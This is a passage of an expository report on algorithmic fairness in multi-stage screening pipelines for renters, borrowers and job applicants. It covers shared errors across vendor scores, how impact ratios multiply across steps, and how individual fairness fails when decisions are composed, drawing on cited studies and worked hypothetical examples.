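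The last row shows a lender who ignores the difference in noise and applies one cut-off to the raw scores. Group B's scores are more spread out, so more of them pass a high cut-off by luck. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that such a rule admits too many people from the noisier group, and that those people are weaker on average. In this example, the approved applicants have an average quality of 1.29 in group A and 0.85 in group B. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) proves that when places are limited, guaranteeing each group a minimum selection rate, as the four-fifths rule does, improves the quality of the people selected. Here, that guarantee would replace some of the weakest choices from group B with better candidates from group A.

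Few landlords know how noisy a score is, and US lenders are not allowed to use race to estimate it. But the vendor's model may adjust for the noise even if nobody intended it to. A model trained to predict repayment will tend to give people with little on file a score near the average for similar thin files, because it has no other information to use. A landlord who applies a single cut-off to these scores could get results like those in the first three rows without knowing that the scores differ in quality.

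### Several scores can repeat one error

A buyer can reduce noise by getting more scores if the scores make different mistakes, but this works poorly if the vendors all rely on the same record.

Suppose a landlord averages k scores for the same applicant. Each score has an error with two parts. One part, c, comes from a record that every vendor uses, so it is the same in all the scores. The other part, e, comes from the vendor's own data or methods and is independent of everything else. The error in the average is then

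c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) ÷ k

The separate errors partly cancel, but c stays the same size however many scores go into the average. The variance of the error is

var(c) + var(e) ÷ k

If both variances are 1 and the landlord buys four scores, the variance of the average is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Someone who believed the scores were independent would divide the total variance of one score, 2, by 4 and get 0.5, and so would think the average much more reliable than it is. Even a hundred scores would not bring the variance below 1.

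Arbuzov gives a general formula for panels of judges with correlated errors. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, k judges are equivalent to k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges. In the example the correlation is 0.5, so the landlord pays for four scores and gets the equivalent of 1.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges.

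The mistake makes decisions too extreme. Suppose again that true quality has a variance of 1, and that an applicant's four scores average −1.5. The correct estimate is −1.5 ÷ 2.25, or about −0.67. A landlord who assumes independent errors would divide by 1.5 and get −1. If the cut-off is −0.8, the landlord would reject the applicant even though the correct estimate is above the cut-off.

One false eviction record can lower several companies' scores for the same person. Suppose a data broker's file wrongly shows a judgment against Ana Torres in an eviction case that the court dismissed. Another landlord buys four scores on her and requires an average of at least 500. With a correct record, each score would be 520, but the false judgment takes 60 points off any score that uses it. If only one scoring company buys the broker's data, her average falls to 505 and she still gets the apartment.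 If all four buy it, her average falls to 460 and the landlord rejects her. The landlord sees four companies rating her a bad risk and may not know that all four ratings rely on the same clerical mistake.

This case is hypothetical, but screening companies do buy eviction records from outside suppliers. When scores share an error, comparing them with one another cannot reveal it. A buyer could compare past scores with how tenants behaved to see whether the vendors tend to be wrong about the same people. That would still miss many false records, because the buyer cannot see how rejected applicants would have behaved as tenants.

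When scores are averaged, shared errors can also widen the relative difference in noise between groups. Suppose false matches are more common in group B, so that the variance of the shared error c is 0.5 for group A and 1.5 for group B, while the variance of each score's separate error e is 1 for both. With one score, the total error variance is 1.5 for group A and 2.5 for group B, or 1.7 times as large. With the average of four scores, it is 0.75 for group A and 1.75 for group B, or 2.3 times as large. Averaging improves accuracy for both groups, but proportionally more for group A.

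Unlike ordinary noise, false eviction records nearly always lower the score. If they affect 2% of one group and 4% of another, and each lowers a person's score by 60 points, the groups' average scores fall by 1.2 and 2.4 points. That 1.2-point difference would be hard to see in a comparison of averages, even though the people affected may be turned down for every apartment they apply for.

Better information would come from a source that doesn't use the same record. Averaging two scores with independent errors, each with a variance of 2, gives an error variance of 1, lower than that of the four overlapping scores. For Ana, a verified history of rent payments would probably add more than a fourth score based on the same court file. Blattner and Nelson's lender model somewhat supports this. When they removed all of the lender's information except the credit score, the share of rejected minority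 applicants who deserved approval rose from 9.7% to 14.0%. For low-income applicants, it rose from 6.2% to 12.6%.

### Repairs to an upstream component

A vendor can't control what its customers do with its product. Some change the cut-off, some add other data and some retrain the vendor's model. Fixing problems at the source seems sensible if they spread downstream, but these changes may limit how well it works.

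Even a different cut-off can undo a vendor's correction for bias. Suppose a vendor adjusts its scores so that both groups average 500, but the standard deviation is 100 for group A and 60 for group B, perhaps because limited data on group B's members keeps their scores close to the average. At a cut-off of 500, half of each group passes and the vendor can report demographic parity. A customer who sets the cut-off at 600 would accept 16% of group A and 5% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.30. The vendor's test would be correct but of little use to this customer, because it applies only to a cut-off of 500.

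More can change when the customer retrains the model. Developers often fine-tune another company's model, which means training it further on their own data. A hiring-software company might do this with a general model for reading résumés. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a survey, reports that biases in the original model tend to carry over to the new one, and that reducing them in the original model is known to reduce how much carries over. Most of this research has been on language models.

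Hopkins and colleagues examined what happens when the downstream developer also has goals of its own. In their theoretical model, the upstream company builds a set of features and combines them using one set of weights. The downstream company keeps the features and learns new weights, r. The upstream company has limited how much its predictions depend on one sensitive attribute, such as sex, and the downstream company wants to limit dependence on another, such as age. Their theorem has the form

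(d ÷ u) × C ≤ size of r ≤ a × D

Here u is the dependence on sex that remained in the upstream model, d is the dependence on sex in the downstream model, and a is the dependence on age. The features, the weights and the types of constraint determine C and D.

The formula does not keep d small, so fine-tuning can bring back the dependence on sex that the upstream company had reduced. But a larger d requires larger weights, which the right-hand side allows only if a is also larger. Reversing the upstream company's repair therefore makes the downstream company's own fairness goal harder to reach. Because C and D vary from case to case, the theorem shows that the two goals can conflict, but not how severe the conflict would be in a real product.

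Hopkins and colleagues also trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to test the idea. The models had to tell water birds from land birds, and the background of each photograph stood in for the sensitive attribute, since water birds usually appear against water. They trained upstream models with fairness penalties of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned each one with separate penalties. They compared the best accuracy the final models could reach at each level of fairness.

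With a stronger upstream penalty, the final models were less accurate at the same level of fairness. The choice of upstream penalty also affected the results more than the choice of downstream penalty did, and using the same definition of fairness for both showed no consistent benefit. A hiring company that bought a model built with a strong fairness penalty might therefore find it harder to make a product that was both accurate and fair by its own standard.

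The experiment used bird photographs, so its results may not carry over to job applications. The downstream developer could retrain only the last layer of the network, so it had to work with whatever features the upstream developer had left. Retraining the whole model would give it more freedom. The experiment also provides little evidence about a landlord who buys a finished score, because the landlord has no features to retrain. The result is best read as evidence that a fairness repair can have side effects for later users, even when the repair is no longer visible.

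A company that repairs a dataset instead of a model can offer later users a conditional guarantee. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026), the company plans for a certain range of models, and the guarantee assumes that later users' models fall within that range. The guaranteed improvement also depends partly on how accurate the planned model is on the repaired data. A broker that prepared its data for simple scoring formulas could not promise the same benefit to a customer with a more flexible model.

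Adding another fix at each stage has been tried before, with mixed results even when one team controlled everything. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested nine fairness techniques alone and in 50 combinations. Some techniques changed the training data, some changed how the model learned, and some changed its final predictions. The tests used a simple model, logistic regression, on four standard datasets about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing.

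Two fixes usually did better than one across nine measures of fairness, although one fix did better in 44% of the comparisons. Three fixes did no better than two, and did worse on measures of predictive performance 75% of the time. With two fixes, the average gap in favourable predictions fell from 12 percentage points to 5. A third fix raised the share of favourable predictions for everyone, which would be of little use to an employer with a fixed number of jobs.

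The results of combining techniques were also hard to predict from the individual techniques. One set of three techniques appeared among the ten best more often than any other. Replacing only its last technique produced the set that appeared most often among the ten worst. A vendor that tested only its own fix could easily miss an effect of this size.

Some of the apparent improvements came from treating people worse. On the income data, 13 interventions narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the model wrongly gave them an unfavourable prediction, but 10 of these made such mistakes more common for men, women or both. Predictive performance also fell more for the disadvantaged groups than for the advantaged ones. It was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of favourable predictions that are correct with the share of deserving people who receive one. The score fell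 from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged groups and from 69% to 61% for the advantaged ones.

An upstream fairness adjustment is most likely to help when the customer uses the same cut-off, serves similar applicants and adds little of its own. It becomes less dependable as the customer changes more. Correcting the underlying record is safer because companies don't have to agree on a definition of fairness. If the broker replaces the false court judgment in Ana's record with the dismissal, all four of her scores can improve. Adding accurate rent payments to a thin file can also make every score that uses them less noisy.

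Even then, the correction has to reach the companies that already hold a copy. A vendor that downloaded the court file last year may keep calculating scores from it after the broker has fixed the entry. If only two of Ana's four vendors have updated their data, her average is 490, and the landlord still turns her down.

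## Screening steps in sequence: when passing each fairness test is enough and when it is not

When a landlord averages several scores, a good one can make up for a bad one. But if Ana Torres has to pass an identity check, a search of court records and a score cut-off in sequence, failing any one of them would end her application.

A landlord may use several screening companies, each of which can show that its own step treats two groups equally. Whether the whole sequence also treats them equally depends largely on which applicants each company counted. Results for the people who actually reached each step can be combined exactly across steps, but results for a wider pool usually can't, even if every figure is correct.

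### Impact ratios multiply

Suppose step 1 passes a share a₁ of group A and b₁ of group B, and step 2 passes shares a₂ and b₂ of the people who remain. Overall, a₁ × a₂ of group A and b₁ × b₂ of group B get through, so group B's selection rate divided by group A's is

(b₁ × b₂) ÷ (a₁ × a₂) = (b₁ ÷ a₁) × (b₂ ÷ a₂)

The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, whatever the reasons people fail. Two steps with ratios of 0.85 each satisfy the four-fifths rule, but together they give 0.72, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

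| Steps | Overall ratio if each step has 0.85 | Ratio each step needs for an overall 0.80 (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

A threshold of 0.8 at each step is therefore too lenient for a long pipeline. Five steps with ratios of 0.95, a gap few auditors would worry about, give a combined ratio of 0.77, which is below the threshold.

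Ratios at different steps can also cancel. If group B passes the first step at 0.8 times group A's rate and the second at 1.25 times group A's rate, the product is 1 and the groups have equal overall selection rates.

The multiplication works only if every step compares B with A. An impact ratio normally compares a group with whichever group did best, and the best-performing group can change from step to step.

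| Group | Pass step 1 | Pass step 2, of those who reach it | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| C | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |

Group B has the highest selection rate overall, even though its impact ratio is only 0.80 at step 1, where group A does best, and 0.80 at step 2, where group C does best. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.64, which would wrongly indicate that group B is at a serious disadvantage.

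*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) gives a real example of ratios multiplying. It audits Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates on another company's platform, TalentClue, then draw up a shortlist for the employer. The data cover about 497,000 candidate–vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022.

| Outcome | Spanish candidates | Candidates from other EU countries | Ratio |
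|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 10.27% | 5.80% | 0.565 |
| Forwarded to the employer, of those shortlisted | 5.04% | 3.45% | 0.684 |
| Forwarded to the employer, of all candidates | 0.518% | 0.200% | 0.386 |

The audit reports the first and last rows. The middle row is calculated from them by division, assuming the agency forwarded only people it had shortlisted. Both steps favoured Spanish candidates, and the combined gap was much wider than the gap at either step.

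Galdón-Clavell treats these figures as indicative, because 14.5% of the records lacked a country of origin and the data did not cover language skills or whether Spain recognised a candidate's qualifications. Discrimination may therefore explain only part of the gap. The audit also found that candidates aged 16 to 25 had the lowest shortlisting rate, but that the differences between age groups were smaller at the hiring stage.

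### When a later step undoes an earlier one

An earlier step can cause a later step's poor ratio. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied this in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, using records of about 799,000 applications to eight US technology companies. They simulated a process in which an algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women and a manager then picks finalists using the same cut-off for everyone.

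For jobs with mostly male applicants, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists. These averages imply that women passed the first step about 2.2 times as often as men and the second step about 0.69 times as often, for an overall ratio of about 1.5. Tested on its own, the manager's step would fail the four-fifths rule, even though the simulated manager held men and women to the same standard and the pipeline as a whole selected women at a higher rate than men.

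To shortlist equal numbers of men and women from a mostly male pool, the algorithm has to set a lower cut-off for women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. A manager who looks for the same qualities as the algorithm will tend to turn more of them down. Parasurama and Ipeirotis proved that the effect of balancing the shortlist depends on the correlation between the manager's scores and the algorithm's. If the two were unrelated, women would make up half of those hired, but balancing the shortlist would change nothing if they were identical.

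In the simulation, women made up only 36% of finalists for engineering jobs, where the algorithm and the manager agreed more than average. A vendor that trains its algorithm to imitate a customer's managers would probably make a balanced shortlist less effective. The researchers suggest looking instead for strong candidates whom managers are likely to overlook.

### Why a test on all applicants says less

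A vendor that tests its product before selling it cannot know which checks a customer will run first, so it has to test on a general pool of applicants. The result may not hold for the people who pass the earlier checks.

Suppose a landlord requires applicants to pass checks by two vendors. Each vendor passes 50% of group A and 50% of group B, so each can truthfully report demographic parity. In group A the vendors pass the same people, so 50% of applicants pass both checks. In group B the vendors' choices are independent, so only 25% pass both.

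| Applicants in the test of the second vendor | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Those who passed the first vendor's check | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Only the second row describes what happens in the pipeline. The ratio assigned to each vendor depends on the order of the checks, so this row does not show that the second vendor is the biased one. If the landlord reversed the order, the other vendor would have the ratio of 0.50, and the overall ratio would stay the same.

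Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Dynamic screening*, point out that two simultaneous evaluations are in effect a sequence if a candidate must pass both. A landlord who receives both reports on the same afternoon therefore has the same problem as one who receives them one after the other.

Separate pass rates do put some limits on the outcome. If two vendors pass shares p and q of a group, the share that passes both must lie between

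max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

The share of a group that passes both checks is highest when everyone who passes the stricter check also passes the other, and lowest when the two vendors' rejections overlap as little as possible. If each check passes 50% of the group, anywhere from none to half of the group could pass both, so the separate pass rates do not determine the joint one.

The limits are tighter when vendors reject few people. In this table, both vendors have the same pass rate for both groups.

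| Each vendor passes | Lowest share that could pass both | Highest share that could pass both | Worst possible impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 70% | 40% | 70% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 0.89 |

If each of the two vendors passes both groups at the same rate, and that rate is at least five-sixths, the ratio between the groups' overall pass rates cannot fall below 0.8, however the vendors' decisions overlap. With three vendors, each would have to pass at least ten-elevenths of each group. Testing each vendor on the full applicant pool is therefore most useful to a landlord who rejects few applicants.

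### Why vendors might agree more about one group

Vendors might agree more about people with long records, because they use much the same facts. For someone with a thin file, each vendor may fill the gaps with its own data and reach a different answer. Blattner and Nelson found noisier credit scores for minority mortgage applicants, and two noisy scores with separate errors agree less often than two precise ones.

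When applicants must pass every check, errors that vendors share exclude fewer reliable renters than independent errors do. Suppose each of two vendors wrongly rejects 10% of reliable renters. If their mistakes are independent, 81% of reliable renters pass both checks. If all the mistakes come from the same false court records, 90% pass, because the renters with false records fail both checks and no other reliable renters are rejected. When a landlord averages the vendors' scores instead, shared errors do more damage than independent ones.

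The effect of agreement also depends on how the decisions are combined. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, modelled college admissions, where an applicant needs only one acceptance. In their model, two groups had the same distribution of scores at each college, but the colleges agreed more about one group. Members of that group were more likely to get no place, because a student rejected by one college was less likely to be accepted by another.

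The two vendors in the landlord example would also produce unequal results if applicants had to pass only one of the checks. 50% of group A and 75% of group B would get through, so group A would be the one at a disadvantage, even though each vendor separately would still pass 50% of each group. Castera and colleagues likewise conclude that making each decision-maker fair separately is not enough.

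Some evidence suggests that differences in agreement are small on average. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the correlation between screeners' and managers' scores for each job. The correlation averaged 0.43, and the average difference between the correlations for men and women was 0.007. But in individual jobs, the correlation for women ranged from 0.4 above that for men to 0.2 below it.

Some of that spread is probably chance, since many of the jobs had few applicants in the test data. The researchers also had only pass or fail decisions, so they used models to infer the underlying scores from résumés. Their estimates cover gender in technology hiring. A difference between renters with long and short credit histories could be larger, because the vendors would have different amounts of information about the two groups.

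### Equal opportunity needs a shared standard

Demographic parity ignores qualifications, so companies can combine their results without agreeing on who is qualified. Equal opportunity does not allow this.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) examines a hiring process with an interview step followed by a hiring step. It uses a flexible version of equal opportunity, which requires the pass rate for qualified minority applicants to be at least 1 + ε times the rate for qualified majority applicants. With ε at zero, the minority rate must be at least equal to the majority rate. An employer might choose an ε above zero to correct for bias elsewhere.

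If the interview step achieves a factor of 1 + ε and the hiring step achieves 1 + δ, the pipeline achieves at least

(1 + ε) × (1 + δ)

The proof treats a qualified person's chance of getting the job as the chance of an interview times the chance of an offer after an interview. Qualified minority candidates' chance of an interview is at least 1 + ε times that of qualified majority candidates, and their chance of an offer after an interview is at least 1 + δ times as high, so their chance of getting the job is at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as high.

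In an example from the paper, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally well qualified as groups, compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. If minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview and the hiring step is neutral, the employer interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires an average of 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority applicants. A neutral interview step followed by a threefold preference for minority applicants in hiring gives the same average result. If the interview step favours minority applicants three to one and the hiring step favours majority applicants by the same ratio, the preferences cancel, and the employer hires an average of 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, in proportion to the applicant pool.

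A later step cannot always correct a disparity created by an earlier one. If the first step passes only 10% of group B and the pipeline eventually accepts 20% of group A, the selection rates will be unequal even if every remaining applicant from group B is accepted. Bower and colleagues make the same point about an employer who interviews only one or two people from a minority group.

The product result depends on three assumptions:

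- Nobody gets the job without passing the interview step.
- The test of the hiring step compares qualified people who were interviewed.
- The test of the interview step compares people who are qualified for the job, even if their applications look weak.

The last assumption is the hardest for separate companies to satisfy. A résumé vendor will naturally test whether its product treats good résumés equally. But as Bower and colleagues note, someone with the skills for a job can have a poor résumé, perhaps because nobody showed them how to write a good one.

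Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job well. Of these, 90 in group A and 60 in group B have strong résumés. The vendor passes every strong résumé and rejects every weak one. The employer then hires half of the capable people it interviews from each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| With strong résumés | 90 | 60 | |
| Vendor's test: strong résumés passed | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
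| Employer's test: capable interviewees hired | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Pipeline: capable applicants hired | 45% | 30% | 0.67 |

Each step shows perfect equal opportunity when tested by its own standard, but the pipeline fails because the vendor's standard excludes more of the capable people in group B. Neither company would see the failure unless someone tested the vendor's step on people who can do the job.

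Rental screening has the same weakness. A credit bureau tests whether its score predicts loan repayment, and a screening company may test whether its own score predicts evictions, but the landlord wants to know who will pay the rent. Ana's unpaid medical bill could make her a poor risk by the bureau's standard, although she has never missed a rent payment. If people like her are more common in one group, the bureau could treat equally good borrowers equally and its score could still lead landlords to reject more good tenants from that group.

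The companies could in principle adopt the landlord's standard, but nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have paid. Services earlier in the sequence may not even learn how accepted applicants turned out. In Barcelona, the agency did not systematically collect information from employers about what happened to the candidates it sent them.

### The cost of parity at every step

Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, distinguish two goals for a selection process. Local fairness requires every step to be fair, while global fairness requires only that the final selection be fair.

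They define local fairness in two ways and prove that these are equivalent. One requires equal pass rates among the people who reach each step. The other requires that, after each step, equal shares of each group's original applicants are still in the running. For demographic parity, let Sᵢ be the share of a group that remains after step i, and let rᵢ be the pass rate at that step among those who reach it. Then

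Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ × rᵢ

No one has been screened out at the start, so S₀ is 1 for both groups. If the groups pass step 1 at equal rates, equal shares of them remain. If they also pass each later step at equal rates, the remaining shares stay equal through the final step. Local fairness therefore guarantees global fairness. The same proof works for equal opportunity if the same people count as qualified at every step.

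The second definition counts people who have passed every step so far. It is easy to confuse with a vendor's test on all applicants, which counts everyone who would pass that vendor's check on its own. The two vendors that each passed 50% of both groups would together fail the second definition, because half of group A but only a quarter of group B remain at the end.

A screening process can be fair overall even if its individual steps are not, as the ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 show. Allowing some imbalance in the early steps can lead to better final choices. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 40 are qualified, and an employer wants to hire 40 from each group. An early test identifies the qualified people in group A perfectly but provides no information about group B, perhaps because their files contain little data. A later interview identifies the qualified people in both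 groups, but the employer can interview only 140 people.

An employer who cares only about the final result can interview the 40 qualified people from group A and all 100 from group B. Everyone it hires is qualified, and both groups have a selection rate of 40%. But the first step passes 40% of group A and 100% of group B, so it would fail almost any component test.

With parity at every step, the employer has to interview 70 people from each group. It finds all 40 qualified people in group A but only about 28 of the 40 in group B, because it has to choose whom to interview from group B at random. To hire equal numbers from each group, it fills the last 12 group B places with unqualified people. Precision, the share of those selected who are qualified, falls from 100% to 85%. The 12 qualified people who are not hired are all from group B, the group for which the early test was least informative.

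Emelianov and colleagues call this loss the price of local fairness. They define it as

best precision with global fairness ÷ best precision with local fairness

In the example, the ratio is 100 ÷ 85, or about 1.18. It can never exceed 1 ÷ (the share of applicants finally selected) or 1 ÷ (the share who are qualified), whichever is smaller. For a process that selects 30% of applicants, the ratio is therefore at most 3.33. The proof compares the best possible selection with choosing people at random, which is locally fair and selects a group with at least as high a share of qualified people as the pool.

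The researchers also calculated the price on three standard datasets about income, reoffending and credit. They reduced each dataset to six yes-or-no facts, split these artificially into two steps and fixed the final selection at 30% of applicants. The price reached 1.6 in some cases, which would mean, for example, that the locally fair rule selected 50 qualified people out of 100 where the globally fair rule selected 80.

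Requiring exact parity at the first step usually caused a smaller loss when the decision-maker knew each person's group from that step. In those cases, though, the best globally fair rule often had very unequal first-step pass rates, with gaps between groups as large as 60 percentage points in some experiments. When the decision-maker learned people's groups later, the best globally fair rule was usually closer to parity at the first step, but requiring exact parity there caused a larger loss.

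These results assume a planner who controls both steps and knows exactly how every fact relates to group and qualification. A landlord who buys checks from separate companies has no such planner, so one vendor cannot safely let an imbalance through in the hope that the next will correct it. Local fairness may therefore be worth some loss of precision, because each company can pursue it without knowing the others' plans, provided it can test the people who reach its step.

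Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) proved in *Multi Stage Screening* that requiring equal opportunity at every step, rather than only at the end, does not lower the best precision an employer can achieve. In their model, the employer has a fixed series of tests and chooses what share of each group's passing and failing candidates to advance. The simplest way to satisfy equal opportunity at every step is to advance a smaller share of those who pass from any group whose qualified members pass more often.

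The drawback is a loss of recall, the share of qualified people who reach the final interview. In one of the paper's examples, qualified members of group A pass the first test 75% of the time and the second 50%. For qualified members of group B, the rates are 50% and 75%. No unqualified person passes both tests.

| Policy | Qualified people who reach the interview, in each group |
|---|---|
| Use only the first test for A and only the second for B | 75% |
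| Require both tests | 37.5% |
| Require both tests and equalise pass rates at each step | 25% |

All three policies satisfy equal opportunity at the end and have perfect precision. Equalising at each step means turning away a third of the group A candidates who pass the first test and a third of the group B candidates who pass the second. An employer with plenty of applicants might hardly notice, but a third of the qualified people who would have passed both tests lose their interviews.

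The two papers reach different conclusions about precision because their models differ. Emelianov and colleagues limit how many people can pass each step, so interviewing an unqualified person uses up a place that a qualified person could have had. Blum and colleagues set no such limit. They also assume that a person's result on each test depends only on their group and whether they are qualified. That assumption fails if two vendors reject the same good tenant because of the same false eviction record.

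Their remedy also requires the employer to treat groups differently. If the employer must apply one rule to everyone, it can lose much more accuracy. Suppose every qualified member of group A passes a test, half of the qualified members of group B pass it, and no unqualified person does. Blum and colleagues point out that the only way to give qualified people equal chances under one rule is to ignore the test. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) covers tests that are noisier for one group. It proves that an employer that gives everyone the same number of these tests and applies the same decision rule cannot get the same outcomes for both groups.

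Adding another check may not help. Lagziel and Lehrer give an example in which a government wants to select the 5% of people at highest risk from an infection. Using one noisy test to select them works better than using that test to choose 10% and then a more accurate test to choose half of those. With two steps, the first test has to let through more low-risk people, and the second sometimes selects them by mistake. The problem arises when selection is strict, and it reverses when most people pass.

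### When component tests are enough

For demographic parity, component tests determine the result of the whole pipeline if four conditions hold:

- An applicant must pass every step, and nobody can re-enter after failing one.
- The tests cover every step, including searches and decisions by staff.
- Each test counts the people who reached that step in this pipeline, at the cut-offs actually in use.
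- Every test compares the same two groups and classifies people in the same way.

The ratios then multiply exactly, and parity at every step guarantees parity at the end. To satisfy only the four-fifths rule, the product must be at least 0.8. For equal opportunity, all the tests must also use the same definition of "qualified" as the final decision.

Barcelona Activa could not have met the second condition. Its staff searched TalentClue's database, but the agency kept no record of the people the search left out, so nobody could calculate an impact ratio for that step. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the data included none of them. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether they had never registered, searches had excluded them or someone had removed their records. The fourth condition was also a problem, because 24% of the records did not give the candidate's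 gender.

Under the third condition, most old test results cannot be reused. A vendor's test for one employer may not apply to another whose applicants or earlier checks are different. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, similarly warns that no single study of fairness is a "portable fairness certificate".

Tests on a wider pool can replace tests on the people who reached each step in two cases. The first is when vendors pass so many people that the limits on the joint pass rate are enough to show whether the full sequence passes the fairness test, as when two vendors each pass five-sixths of every group. The second is when the vendors' decisions are independent within each group, because earlier checks then don't affect later pass rates. Decisions are unlikely to be independent when vendors buy the same court and credit records.

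Even when all the conditions hold, the conclusion applies only to the groups tested. In Barcelona, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's for jobs with mid-range salaries, and about 0.77 times men's among people aged 46 to 55. The conclusion also doesn't extend to individual fairness, because each component can satisfy it while the whole pipeline does not. Whether the law excuses an unequal step when the final result is balanced is a separate question.

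The four conditions also require records, by group, of who reached each step and who passed it. Anyone with those records could test demographic parity end to end by counting how many people in each group applied and how many were accepted. A landlord whose component tests meet the conditions therefore still has to collect end-to-end data. Component tests are more useful for finding where a gap arose, although when two checks overlap, the answer can depend on which check came first.

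## Combining outputs by rule, and judging people against a changing pool

Selection rates describe groups, but Ana Torres might care more about whether another renter with the same income and payment record had a better chance than she did. Individual fairness, which deals with that comparison, is harder to preserve than demographic parity when a pipeline combines several decisions.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, began the formal study of systems built from parts that are each fair on their own. For a yes-or-no decision, their definition of individual fairness is

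|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) is the chance that person u gets the favourable decision. D(u, v) is the distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they are equally suited for this decision. If the distance is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This is a Lipschitz condition, which means that a small difference between two people can produce only a small difference in their chances.

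The distance depends on the task, so two people could be identical as tenants and far apart as software engineers. Dwork and Ilvento call the need for an agreed set of distances the main practical barrier to using the definition. A hard cut-off also breaks the condition, because if a landlord requires a score of 500, a renter with 500 is certain to pass and one with 499 is certain to fail. A fair rule would need some randomness near the cut-off, and few landlords would want that. The theory is therefore most useful for finding problems that would remain even if every component met a stricter standard than real ones do.

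### Decisions that compete for the same person

Suppose a website has room for one advert. A household-goods retailer and an employer can each bid for the space, and the retailer wins if both do. Maya and Leo are equally qualified for the job, but Maya is more likely to buy household goods, so the retailer bids for her 60% of the time and for Leo 20% of the time. The employer bids for each of them 50% of the time.

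Both advertisers are fair by their own standards. But Maya sees the job advert only if the retailer doesn't bid and the employer does, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. Leo sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

In general, if the retailer bids with probability p and the employer with probability p′, the chance of seeing the job advert is

(1 − p)p′

Two people who are equal for the job have the same p′. If the retailer treats them differently, their values of p differ, so their chances of seeing the job advert differ too, unless the employer never bids for them. Their distance for the job is 0, so any difference violates individual fairness. This proves the simplest case, and Dwork and Ilvento's full theorem covers any rule for choosing between the bids and almost any pair of tasks. It shows that fair components can fail in this way, but not how often. They cite field studies as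 evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In one, by Lambrecht and Tucker, job adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because of competition for some audiences.

The same formula describes a lender that runs a fraud check before its credit model. If p is the chance that the fraud check stops an application and p′ is the chance that the credit model approves it, the chance of a loan is (1 − p)p′. Two applicants with equal credit risk will have different chances of a loan if the fraud check is more likely to flag one of them. The lender could reasonably defend this difference if the flags predict fraud, but less easily if they mostly pick out people who have recently moved.

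Fixing the gap between groups can hide a gap within one of them. Suppose the employer's advert reaches 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, because the retailer outbids it for all 40 women who are mothers. The employer then bids more for women and reaches 50 of the other 60. The advert now reaches half of each sex, but still no mothers. Dwork and Ilvento point out that an employer may have no data on who is a parent, and may not be allowed to collect any, so it could not easily find the problem.

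### When one acceptance is enough

A renter who applies to several landlords needs only one of them to say yes. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, two groups have the same average chance of acceptance, but those chances are distributed differently within each group. Each person applies twice, and the decisions are independent.

| | One application | At least one acceptance from two |
|---|---|---|
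| Everyone in group A | 75% | 93.75% |
| Half of group B | 100% | 100% |
| The other half of group B | 50% | 75% |
| Average for group B | 75% | 87.5% |

A member of group A fails both applications with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. In group B, half the people are certain to succeed the first time, so a second application doesn't help them. The groups' average success rates are equal after one application but differ by 6.25 percentage points after two.

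In the example, the gap between any two people does not grow, and the largest gap falls from 50 points to 25. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that a group test can indicate a problem even when individual fairness holds, and they call the violated group condition a technicality. This seems too dismissive for housing, since the share of people left without an apartment is twice as high in group B (12.5%) as in group A.

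Individual fairness can also fail when one acceptance is enough. If two people have chances p and q on each application, the gap between them after two applications is

(p − q)(2 − p − q)

The gap grows if p and q add up to less than 1. With chances of 50% and 10%, it rises from 40 points to 56 after two applications and 60 after three. It falls below 40 only after the ninth, when even the weaker applicant has a good chance of at least one acceptance. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another fair decision-maker is safe if everyone already has at least a 50% chance of an acceptance and the new one gives everyone at least 50% too. Renters with poor records may be well below that.

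People who can afford more applications have a further advantage. Suppose two equally suitable renters each have a 50% chance per application. The one who can pay only one application fee has a 50% chance of getting an apartment, while the one who can pay two has a 75% chance. All these figures assume independent decisions, which is unrealistic if the landlords buy the same score.

### When every check must agree

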